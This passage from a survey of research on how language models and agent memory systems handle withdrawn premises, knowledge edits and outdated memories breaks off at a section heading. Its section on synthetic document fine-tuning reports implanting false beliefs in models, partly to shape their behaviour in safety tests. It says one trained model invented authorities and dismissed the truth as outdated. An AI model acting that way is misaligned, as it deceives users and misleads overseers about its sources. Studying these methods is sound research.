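In one ProofWriter problem, reasoning did not help. The facts state that the bald eagle is big and that it is blue, and a rule states that if the eagle is big then it is blue. In one version, the researchers withdrew only the fact that the eagle is blue, so that conclusion still followed from the rule. All five models missed this when they explained their answers, including Qwen3-32B, which had been right when it answered immediately. In the other version, the researchers also withdrew the rule, so the right answer was "Unknown". Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could no longer be derived, then answered "False", confusing a statement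 that has lost its support with one that is false.

A model's own earlier answer might also influence its second one. To test this in nine of the models, Park and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, from the last position in the prompt to the earlier answer, the original evidence, or both. On Priority problems where the answer should have stayed the same, hiding the earlier answer raised accuracy by 0.9 points on average, while hiding the evidence lowered it by 12.3. That suggests the earlier answer was not the main problem, but the effect varied widely between models. Hiding the earlier answer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22 points and lowered Gemma3-4B's by 18. The other tasks showed no consistent difference between hiding the answer and hiding the evidence.

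The method also fails to hide the text completely. Other positions in the prompt already contain information from it, and the model can still read it once it starts writing. Hiding both the evidence and the earlier answer barely changed the average results on FOLIO, which could not have happened if the models had lost access to the premises.

### Models that keep what they should drop

Other tests also find the opposite error. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests seven models on 2,400 artificial scenarios and checks their answers against the postulates of AGM theory. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, as the success and consistency postulates require. But they systematically violated two other postulates, inclusion and preservation. Inclusion, which *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) writes as K * p ⊆ Cn(K ∪ {p}), allows only new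 beliefs that follow from the old ones together with the new information, p. Preservation, as AGM-Bench uses the term, requires beliefs unrelated to the new information to stay the same.

AGM-Bench also tests repeated revision, using conditions that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed in 1997. Under one of these conditions, if a second piece of information contradicts the first, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had received only the second. For example, an agent might first hear that its thermocouple reads exactly 40 degrees high, and later that it reads exactly 10 degrees high. Its final beliefs should be the same as if it had never heard the 40-degree figure.

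Under repeated revision, the models showed both severe inertia (keeping retracted information) and collateral damage (dropping beliefs that the new evidence did not affect). These correspond to stale conclusions and over-retraction. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but declined faster as revisions accumulated. They may not have ended up worse, since they started from a higher level. Still, an agent on a long project will revise its beliefs many times, and good results after one revision may be weak evidence of how it will do after ten.

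Small models can stick to their old answer after a single premise changes. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) edited one premise in FOLIO and ProofWriter problems, showed the model the edited list, and asked the question again. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the edit added support for a conclusion, but wrong every time the edit removed support or added a fact that defeated the conclusion. Qwen3-4B also failed every item in which a premise was removed, while Phi-4-mini got two-thirds of them right.

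Each model was tested on only 20 or 30 problems, so the exact rates are unreliable. The test also can't distinguish sound judgement from a habit of answering "Uncertain", because that is always the right answer when support is removed. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "Uncertain" to everything after the edit and got all the removals right. Only problems whose conclusions still have support after the removal, like those of Park and colleagues, can make this distinction.

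*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to corrections that arrive late. In its benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model receives evidence one piece at a time and must list every hypothesis that is still possible. The two tasks are finding a hidden rule about sets of three numbers and finding a fault in an electrical circuit.

Suppose the rule is either "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10", and the model is told that 3, 8, 1 satisfies it. Those numbers do not ascend, so the model should rule out the first hypothesis. If a later message corrects this to say that 3, 8, 1 does not satisfy the rule, the model should drop the second hypothesis and bring back the first. A research agent faces the same task when a thermocouple fault removes its reason for rejecting catalyst Z.

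Qwen3.5-9B failed to update correctly on 60% of the rule problems and 63% of the circuit problems. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted a problem as failed if the model got it wrong in any of several attempts. The model failed more often when the gap between the faulty evidence and its correction was longer. When the researchers asked it to rank all the hypotheses, those the correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom.

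BeliefTrack also tests whether models keep their beliefs when they should, but it does this by adding redundant evidence, without withdrawing a premise. Qwen3.5-9B failed 47% of these problems when they involved rules and 43% when they involved circuits. The model therefore changed beliefs it should have kept, as well as keeping beliefs it should have changed. However, these problems don't measure whether a model retracts too much after a premise is withdrawn.

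### Why the errors point in different directions

Park and colleagues found both kinds of error, so the studies conflict less than they seem to. When the answer should have changed to "Unknown", Qwen3-4B was right 91.0% of the time on FOLIO but only 15.4% on ProofWriter. The model and the form of the notice were the same, so the difference must come from the problems. Dhanda also found that this model failed on ProofWriter when support disappeared.

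One possible explanation is that some notices point to the answer more directly than others. In the Priority task, the withdrawn statement names the candidate the model has just chosen, which may be enough to make it choose another. A ProofWriter notice lists three facts or rules that may be several steps removed from the conclusion, and a model that doesn't retrace those steps has no obvious reason to change its answer. The bald eagle problem fits this explanation, because the notice withdrew the very statement in question and the models gave it up too readily. But that is only one problem, chosen for the errors it produced, and none of these experiments varies the notice while keeping the problem the same.

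Accuracy also depends on how hard the new answer is to find. In the Priority task, the model only has to read off the highest remaining score. In bAbI, it has to go back to an earlier report and ignore a later one that is still visible in the conversation. Accuracy on bAbI answers that should change fell to 56.4%, though some of the errors may be answers of "Unknown" rather than the old location, so they may not all reflect inertia.

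Longer delays and repeated revisions probably increase inertia. Park and colleagues withdraw evidence once, immediately after the first answer. BeliefTrack shows that a longer delay makes updating less reliable, and AGM-Bench finds severe inertia after several revisions. With each step, the model has more text in its context that it wrote or read while the old premise still held.

Finally, a test can only find errors in the beliefs it checks. Park and colleagues ask about one conclusion per problem, so a model could answer correctly and still have wrongly abandoned other conclusions. AGM-Bench tests for this error. A research agent with hundreds of conclusions could easily make both errors, keeping C4 because its connection to the thermocouple is indirect and dropping C2 because its notes mention the thermocouple by name.

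### Instructions help less than training

The easiest remedy would be to add instructions after the withdrawal notice. Park and colleagues tested several kinds on five models. The most successful were to judge from the remaining evidence, for example by excluding what had been withdrawn and keeping the previous answer "if it is still supported". When answers should have stayed the same, these instructions raised average accuracy across the four tasks by 3.2 points, to about 45%. Instructions to be careful and accurate, with no mention of the remaining evidence, raised it by 1.4 points.

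The gains varied by task. On the Priority task, the instruction to use the remaining evidence added 8.6 points, but general advice to be careful added 7.0. On FOLIO, both instructions slightly lowered accuracy. Asking models to verify their previous answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points when the answer should have stayed the same and lowered it by 1.7 when the answer should have changed.

In BeliefTrack, Xu and colleagues tried a much more detailed prompt that told the model to keep a list of valid evidence, recheck every hypothesis against it, and restore hypotheses when the evidence against them no longer held. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved but still failed at least 80% of the updates. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, failures to update rose from 60% to 69% on the rule problems and hardly changed on the circuit problems. A sentence in an agent's instructions about reconsidering old conclusions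 is therefore unlikely to help much.

Training had a much larger effect. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same five models, training them further on pairs made from 250 problems from a particular task. When answers should have stayed the same, average accuracy on new problems from that task rose by between 32 and 53 points. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the Priority task.

Little of this carried over to other tasks. Models trained only on the Priority task gained 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI when the answer should have stayed the same. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on FOLIO. The models may have learned habits that suit one kind of problem, such as comparing all three scores, without learning to reassess evidence in general. Training one model on all four tasks in turn improved it on all of them, but it sometimes lost part of its gains when the training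 didn't revisit earlier examples.

Xu and colleagues had more success with transfer. They used reinforcement learning, with a program rewarding the model according to how closely its list of hypotheses matched the correct one. After training only on the rule problems, Qwen3.5-9B failed to update on 21% of the circuit problems, down from 63%. Training on circuits cut its failures on the rule problems from 60% to 34%. In both cases, it also became better at keeping its beliefs when nothing relevant had changed.

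Both BeliefTrack tasks require the model to list the surviving hypotheses, so this transfer is a smaller step than going from candidates' scores to logical proofs. It does show that at least part of the skill can transfer between subjects. A research agent would need the skill to transfer much further, because its next failed assumption may concern a dataset, a cell line or a piece of software that did not appear in any training problem.

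### Newer models and less obvious failures

None of these experiments tested the frontier models of late 2026. The newest frontier models tested were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, which Xu and colleagues tried on 135 rule problems in a pilot study. All three made substantial errors. But the problems included irrelevant remarks meant to distract the models, so the pilot mainly measures whether they can ignore distractions and is a weaker test of how they handle withdrawn evidence.

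Current frontier models would probably do well on the Priority task. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from 2025, handles it almost perfectly, and four smaller models get at least 94% of the harder cases right when they write a short reason first. Late corrections and long series of revisions are a more serious test, and the published results on them give less reason for confidence, especially if newer reasoning models share the decline that AGM-Bench found in early ones.

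These prompts would help even a stronger model a lot. The experimenter tells the model that a premise has been withdrawn, quotes it, and asks about a particular conclusion. The problems are short and artificial, with a handful of premises and a small set of possible answers. Outside such tests, nobody tells the catalyst agent which conclusions to recheck, and they can become outdated without any notice.

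## Experiments that change a fact in a model's weights

Besides the facts in its prompt, a language model relies on facts it learned in training. These are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Some of these facts are wrong and others go out of date, but retraining a large model from scratch is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed knowledge editing, which alters a trained model so that it gives a new answer about one fact. The model should then also change its answers to connected questions, and several groups have tested whether it does.

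### One edit and what should follow from it

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use "ripple effects" to mean the other facts that must also change when one fact is edited. Their main example gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. After an edit like this, they test the model with six kinds of question.

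| Criterion | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Now includes Nicholas's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Nicholas |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Nicholas |
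| Preservation | Who else is Prince's sibling? | Still includes Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | Same as before |

The first four criteria look for stale answers, and the last two look for damage to facts that the edit should not affect.

Cohen and colleagues generated such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build the RippleEdits benchmark. Its three subsets contain 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 edits about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. These add up to 4,000, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 5,000. The edits in the last two subsets are deliberately false, such as making London the capital of France. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average.

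The researchers compared three ways of changing the weights. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more local one. ROME makes a small change to the weights in one layer, where the fact appears to be stored. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. They also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights.

The researchers counted only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, models with edited weights averaged between 38% and 66% on the connected questions. Putting the fact in the prompt scored more than 10 points higher than editing the weights with ROME on GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion). GPT-3, tested only with prompts, averaged 78% to 90% on the three subsets.

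GPT-3 scored below those averages on logical generalization questions, getting only 31% right for popular subjects and 33% for recent facts. In a sample of 100 answers to such questions, 49 were noncommittal.

In 200 wrong answers from LLaMA after a ROME edit, the most common failure was a response like "unknown", at 45%. LLaMA gave the old answer in 20.5% and another wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest. When the fact was in the prompt instead, "unknown" made up 71% of the failures.

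### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains. Each question links two to four facts, and an edit changes one or more of them. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister in place of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change as well.

GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, could recall every fact in the original chains and answered 40.5% of the multi-step questions before editing. After ROME edits, it could recall all the facts needed for 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the questions, or 19.9% when prompted to work step by step. The edited model could therefore often recall the new fact and the facts connected to it, but failed to combine them.

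Zhong and colleagues did much better with MeLLo, which leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits in a separate list. The model breaks a question into smaller ones, drafts an answer to each, and checks the draft against the list before continuing. MeLLo works out each answer again when someone needs it, rather than searching for everything that a new fact affects. This is much like Doyle and Wellman's proposal to check a conclusion's support just before using it.

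### Edits follow storage more than logic

In 2024, researchers found a pattern in which connected facts change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, calculated a gradient for each fact, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the model's answer. They then compared the gradients of two facts, x and y:

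GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q is a question and a is its answer. A value near 1 means the same adjustment to the weights would make both answers more likely. Edits tended to carry over more between facts that were more similar by this measure, with a correlation of up to 0.85.

Gradient similarity between two facts need not match their logical relationship. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation are very similar, so an edit that strengthens one strengthens the other. An edited model might also answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. Qin and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and have not shown that gradient similarity causes ripple effects.

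Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, also looked at unrelated facts and found that gradient similarity only moderately predicted how much an edit would disturb them. They got better predictions from a simpler measure, the similarity between the model's internal activity in a single layer as it processed each fact, which correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.9 with the size of the disturbance. In their illustration, updating a political fact changes what the model predicts about music.

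Some papers use "ripple effect" for this unwanted damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is one of them, and reports that a leading editing method severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes RippleEdits and reports both kinds of error together. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but the edits also spoiled 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, a newer method than ROME, made more of the wanted changes (66.8% against 60.5%) but also did more damage (71.2% against 65.9%). GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts, had the best result on both measures, so making more of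 the wanted changes does not always mean doing more damage.

It is unclear whether larger models solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME scored higher on larger models. But *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) counted correct answers that became wrong after an update, and found them up to five steps away from the changed fact. These errors extended further in larger models.

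Editing a fact in a model's weights can leave a dependent conclusion unchanged and alter an unrelated one, because the weights, unlike a truth-maintenance system, contain no record of which conclusions depend on which facts.

### Twelve problems with editing a belief

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the field has not settled what counts as a successful edit. They list twelve problems in three groups.

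- Five concern the right response to a new fact. It depends on background beliefs that testers rarely check. A fact may be compatible with several different worlds. Some edits, such as making the moon out of cheese, have consequences that nobody can work out. Edits usually arrive without a source or any context. And an agent with other goals should not spend unlimited computation on keeping its beliefs consistent.
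- Three concern building tests. It is hard to say how much one fact should change the probability of another, such as whether a new species is venomous once we learn that it is a vertebrate. Many test facts are vague. And most tests replace a truth with a falsehood, although the practical purpose is to correct errors.
- Four concern whether models have beliefs to edit. A model may be imitating many different authors, or it may be more like a database than an agent. A few training steps on one sentence may not trigger any process of belief revision. And a model can express confidence both in its wording and in the probabilities it gives to words, so an edit may change one and not the other.

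The problem of many possible worlds matters most for failed assumptions. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues note that denying a known fact often leaves several possibilities open in the same way. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we do not know where they live instead.

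Most editing experiments avoid this difficulty by supplying a replacement fact. They test what belief change theory calls revision, whereas a failed assumption often requires only contraction, which means giving up a belief without replacing it. The catalyst agent should answer "unknown" when asked for the best catalyst until it has reanalysed its data, but RippleEdits counts "unknown" as a failure.

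### A test against an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world so that there would be a definite right answer. They used Wikidata entries to generate 204 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple sentences about people and things, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them from scratch. Some facts in this world make others more likely; for example, where someone studied affects their probable occupation.

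They gave the same sentences to a Bayesian model, which calculates exactly how probable each fact should be. For an occupation, it considers every place where the person might have studied:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school)

Suppose an edit sets a model's probability that someone attended a school of architecture to 95%. If 60% of students there become architects, compared with 2% elsewhere, the model's probability that this person is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 57%.

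The researchers edited their language model by fine-tuning it on each new fact, which it learned every time. They then looked at connected questions whose most probable answer should also have changed. The model answered 97% of these questions correctly before the edit, but only 1% afterwards. In one example, changing a woman's university should have changed her likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change. The edits had little effect on facts about other people.

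The model was tiny and had not learned what words like "not" and "or" mean, so a larger one might do better. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a new fact perfectly and still give almost none of the answers that the fact makes most likely.

### Why the scores are hard to read

Outside an artificial world like this one, test designers have to decide what follows from an edit, and some of their decisions are doubtful. Qin and colleagues expect a model that has learned that DiCaprio is a Syrian citizen to conclude that he now mainly speaks Arabic. But someone who grew up speaking English could become a Syrian citizen and still mainly speak English. A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model that kept its old answer failed to propagate the edit or reasoned sensibly about how people acquire languages.

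Scores for different methods can also cover different questions, because RippleEdits counts only edits that took hold. A method that fails on the hard edits is tested only on the easy ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the benchmark to models that generate text by filling in hidden words. Between 18 and 99 out of 100 edits took hold, depending on the conditions. When the researchers compared conditions on the same successful edits, only eight or nine were left to test logical generalization.

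### Training on documents that take the fact for granted

Newer work often trains the model on text about the new fact instead of making a targeted edit to its weights. Training on a bare statement of the fact is usually not enough for the model to draw conclusions from it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested this with invented facts. On syllogisms, models did much better with the facts in the prompt than after training on them. Performance improved further when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the facts in its prompt. *PropMEND* (2025) likewise describes existing ways of injecting knowledge as largely failing to propagate it, and cites evidence that training on synthesized documents helps.

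Synthetic document fine-tuning takes this approach furthest. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and research papers that treat a claim as true, and developers train the target model on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues implanted 24 false claims this way, one at a time, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

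The researchers first wrote a description of a world in which the claim was true, including its background and some of its implications. This helps define what else should change with the claim. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of a year might change or some mechanism might preserve it, and the description can specify which. Part of the propagation therefore happens before training, when someone works out what the claim implies.

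One of the claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. The researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their working temperature. Models trained on the documents generally used the implanted claims in such tasks, as did models given the claims in a persuasive prompt. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make models use them.

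To challenge the claims, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only in their prompt often gave it up, but those trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

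Such inconsistency makes belief hard to measure. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies but few clear-cut beliefs that anyone could check, and that the main problem is finding good measures.

The effects spread less far in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which reports training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks. This may be partly because the documents concerned broad, contested subjects, whereas an oven temperature has fairly definite consequences.

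Each new claim normally requires another round of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model, based on Qwen3-8B, to treat the contents of a special section of its prompt as existing knowledge. They scored an answer as a success only if it relied on the claim and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions about claims the model had not seen in training, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model still abandoned the claim more often than models trained on documents about a single claim, but it was better at telling real things from invented ones.

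Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would behave during safety tests as if a false claim were true, so part of their aim was to hide where the claim came from. A research agent's sources need to be visible. Their model sometimes made up authorities to support a claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. An agent that did this could give plausible reasons for a conclusion that were unrelated to how it reached the conclusion, and anyone tracing a failed assumption through those reasons would look in the wrong places.

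### What carries over to research agents

A model's weights contain no separate record of which conclusions depend on which facts. Suppose a model has learned the results of studies that used the misidentified cell line ALVA-31. A developer could correct what the model states about the line's identity, but the experiments give little reason to expect that this would also correct what it states about the affected results. The developer would have to find those results in the literature and train the model on the corrections too.

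Most research agents run on a model whose weights stay fixed during a project. The catalyst agent's assumption about its thermocouple, and everything it concluded from the readings, exist only in its context and files, and it would learn of the fault there too. Poor scores for edited weights are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond. The prompt-based results in RippleEdits are closer to its situation and more encouraging, but the researchers put the new fact directly before each question, so the model did not have to find it.

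The challenges in Slocum and colleagues' study are closer to a problem that agents could face, because the false claim was in the model's weights and the objection was in the prompt. If an agent's model had learned a mistaken finding from thousands of papers, a correction in its notes might not stop the agent from using the finding. However, the main tests used arguments and general warnings, and a failed calibration or a retraction notice that names the claim might be more persuasive.

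## Tests of outdated memories in AI agents

A research agent stores most of its earlier conclusions outside the model, in files or a database, and works only with what its memory system retrieves for the current task. In 2026 several groups tested whether such systems detect outdated records. Most of the tests involve personal assistants or software releases, not research. But they resemble a long project more than a single-prompt test does, because the old record and the information that undermines it are many sessions apart.

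### Why memory search returns outdated records

After each session, a language model reads the transcript and saves short statements, such as "the user cycles to work". When a new request arrives, the system compares it with the stored statements and passes the closest matches to the model that will answer. It usually measures closeness with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.

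A memory that closely matches a request can still be out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg at basketball. If the user then asks for help planning the week's commute, the request closely matches the record about cycling but not the one about the broken leg.

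Chao and colleagues asked LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested, directly whether an outdated fact still held, and examined the 20 records it retrieved. The newer evidence was among them in 77.5% of cases but ranked first in only 5.2%, while the outdated record ranked first in 88.2%. Better ranking might not have been enough, because even when the newer evidence was retrieved, the answer was wrong 56.1% of the time.

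LightMem could also have corrected its records earlier, when it saved the new evidence. At that point it looked up the three most similar entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update.

### Direct and propagated conflicts

The STALE benchmark contains 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, set in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In each scenario, a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without openly contradicting it. In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who has given Seattle as their home later talks about getting the electricity and water connected at a flat they have just taken in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief about cycling. The catalyst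 agent faces a propagated conflict because a calibration report mentions a thermocouple but no catalysts.

Each scenario comes with three questions, for a total of 1,200:

- A direct question asks about the old belief, such as whether the user still commutes by bicycle.
- A loaded question takes the old belief for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
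- A practical question mentions neither remark, but a good answer depends on the newer one. A request for a commuting plan is an example.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

| System | Direct conflict: direct / loaded / practical | Propagated conflict: direct / loaded / practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 30 / 71 | 69 / 14 / 55 | 55.2 |
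| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 4 / 39 | 42 / 3.5 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 2 / 29 | 9 / 2 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 0 / 11 | 9.5 / 0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 52.5 / 1 / 23.5 | 21.5 / 0.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91 / 78 / 32 | 89 / 75 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among models without a memory system, at 55.2%. When asked directly, it recognised 92% of the direct conflicts, but when questions about those conflicts assumed the outdated information was still true, it resisted that premise only 30% of the time. Nearly every system did worse on propagated conflicts than on direct ones. Four other memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini scored between 5.1% and 8.3%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini's score when it read the history directly, although Chao and colleagues had to shorten that history to fit.

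The loaded questions may make the models look worse than they are. Someone who asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day has given newer evidence that they still ride, and a model could reasonably believe them. But a research agent's own notes can create the same problem. If its task list includes "tune the process for X, the best catalyst", the next step presupposes C1 without anyone having asked whether C1 still holds.

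STALE also cannot detect over-retraction, where an assistant abandons beliefs that still hold. All its questions concern beliefs that no longer hold, so an assistant that distrusted every old memory could do well on the direct and loaded questions.

In response, Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that checks old records when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into a fixed scheme of life domains and smaller slots, then searches the slot that the new information concerns and others it might affect. For each old record it finds, a language model decides whether to keep it, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. The last option lets the system drop a belief without replacing it, which is what the catalyst agent needs to do with C1.

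CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on direct and loaded questions. It scored much lower on practical questions, reaching 32% for direct conflicts compared with Gemini's 71%. Blocking an old belief does not guarantee that the model will use the new information in its next decision.

### PACMI, with links from annotators

CUPMem doesn't record which memories depend on which, so it has to judge this afresh each time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store the dependencies in a graph, much as truth-maintenance systems do, and label each link by type. A link can show that one memory supports another or that a decision uses a memory.

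In their example, a remembered fact about a hotel supports a claim, and the agent has used that claim in a booking decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out. A language model classifies the news as an update to the remembered fact, and an algorithm follows the links from there. Every record ends up in one of four states:

- Active records can support current answers. Anything the algorithm does not reach stays active.
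- Superseded records state an old value that newer evidence has replaced, like the fact about the hotel.
- Records that need verification relied on something that changed, like the claim.
- Historical-only records, like the booking decision, mainly serve questions about the past.

The benchmark has 100 cases. Each contains six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that assumes the outdated fact, and one about the past. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, and the best competing method made 29.

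It is much less clear that following the links improved the answers. When the researchers switched this propagation off, errors rose from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057). A separate component, which checks whether a question assumes something outdated, had a much larger effect. Without it, errors on the 100 questions with outdated assumptions rose from 3 to 50.

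The small cases probably explain the weak result for propagation. PACMI retrieves five records at a time from a store of six memories and one new item, so the answering model received the new evidence 98.7% of the time and could infer the consequences itself. Propagation could matter more in a store of thousands of records, where the answering model would receive only a small part.

Annotators supplied all the dependency links, and the correct state of each memory follows mechanically from them. PACMI's perfect score at finding affected memories therefore shows only that the algorithm follows links correctly. Every case has the same short chain of three memories, in which the first supports the second and the third uses the second. The update should invalidate every memory further down the chain, so the benchmark cannot test whether PACMI retracts memories it should keep when it follows links.

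### Tether, with links from the conversation

Several of the same researchers then had a language model find the links. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system called Tether and a benchmark called FALLOUT. In the benchmark, an agent decides over many sessions whether to publish items such as software libraries. It can check whether an item passes verification, but each check has a cost. An item passes only if everything it depends on passes too.

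In one history, a library uses a model signed with a cryptographic key. In session 1, the user pastes a document describing both dependencies. The agent checks the library, the model and the key, and all three pass. In session 23, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish the library. The stored verdict on the library was true when the agent saved it, and neither the verdict nor the request includes any reference to the key.

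An agent usually has access to its reasons when it reaches a verdict, even if it loses track of them later. In Tether, the model that writes the memory therefore saves each verdict with the exact versions of the items it rests on. Before each new request, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed, the program presents the verdict as unsettled, and the agent normally checks it again.

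The table covers 1,364 items whose failure occurred upstream. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna filled every role. The last column is an average over all 2,903 test items.

| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Separate facts, dropping all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
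| No memory, checking everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Without the links, the agent still published 25% of the failing items, even when both it and the memory writer could see every record in the store. With separate facts, the agent published 55% of the items one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away.

Dropping every verdict after a failure was as safe as Tether, but needed about a third more checks. Deliberately over-retracting like this can make sense for an agent with poor records. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the trade-off. An agent has a record of a finished piece of software and a record of an audit, and a joint release needs both. The audit then turns out to be invalid. On the paper's scale, the average loss is 0.25 if the agent keeps both records, 0.125 if it resets both, because it sometimes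 repeats finished work, and zero if it corrects only the audit. The exact figures depend on the chosen weights, but the example shows that resetting everything can be better than doing nothing and still worse than correcting only the invalid record.

Tether wrongly withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that still held, always because something they depended on had a newer version.

One of FALLOUT's three settings is a research pipeline of datasets, protocols, analyses and papers. Of the items with an upstream failure, the agent published 60% when it had only separate facts and less than 1% with Tether. This setting is the closest any of these tests comes to research, but the items are invented names, and the agent never has to interpret data.

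Tether's performance depends on how many links the writer records. When a relation appeared in the conversation together with the verdict it supported, the writer missed only 4 of 2,578 links. In a smaller test, Wang, Wu and colleagues moved the relations into separate sessions. The writer then missed 16% of the links if the relation came before the verdict and 34% if it came after, and the agent published 9.4% and 22.1% of the items with upstream failures, respectively. Almost all the harm came from missing links. The agent published 40 of 81 failing items with a missing link, but only 1 of 370 with a complete chain.

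A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed 7% of the links even when the relation and the verdict appeared together in the conversation. It also did not record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. When this model was both writer and agent, Tether let through 30% of the items with upstream failures.

FALLOUT's text spells out every link, so the benchmark does not test whether a writer would think to record an assumption. The catalyst agent, for example, may never write down its assumption that its thermocouple is accurate.

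### TRACE, with links inferred afterwards

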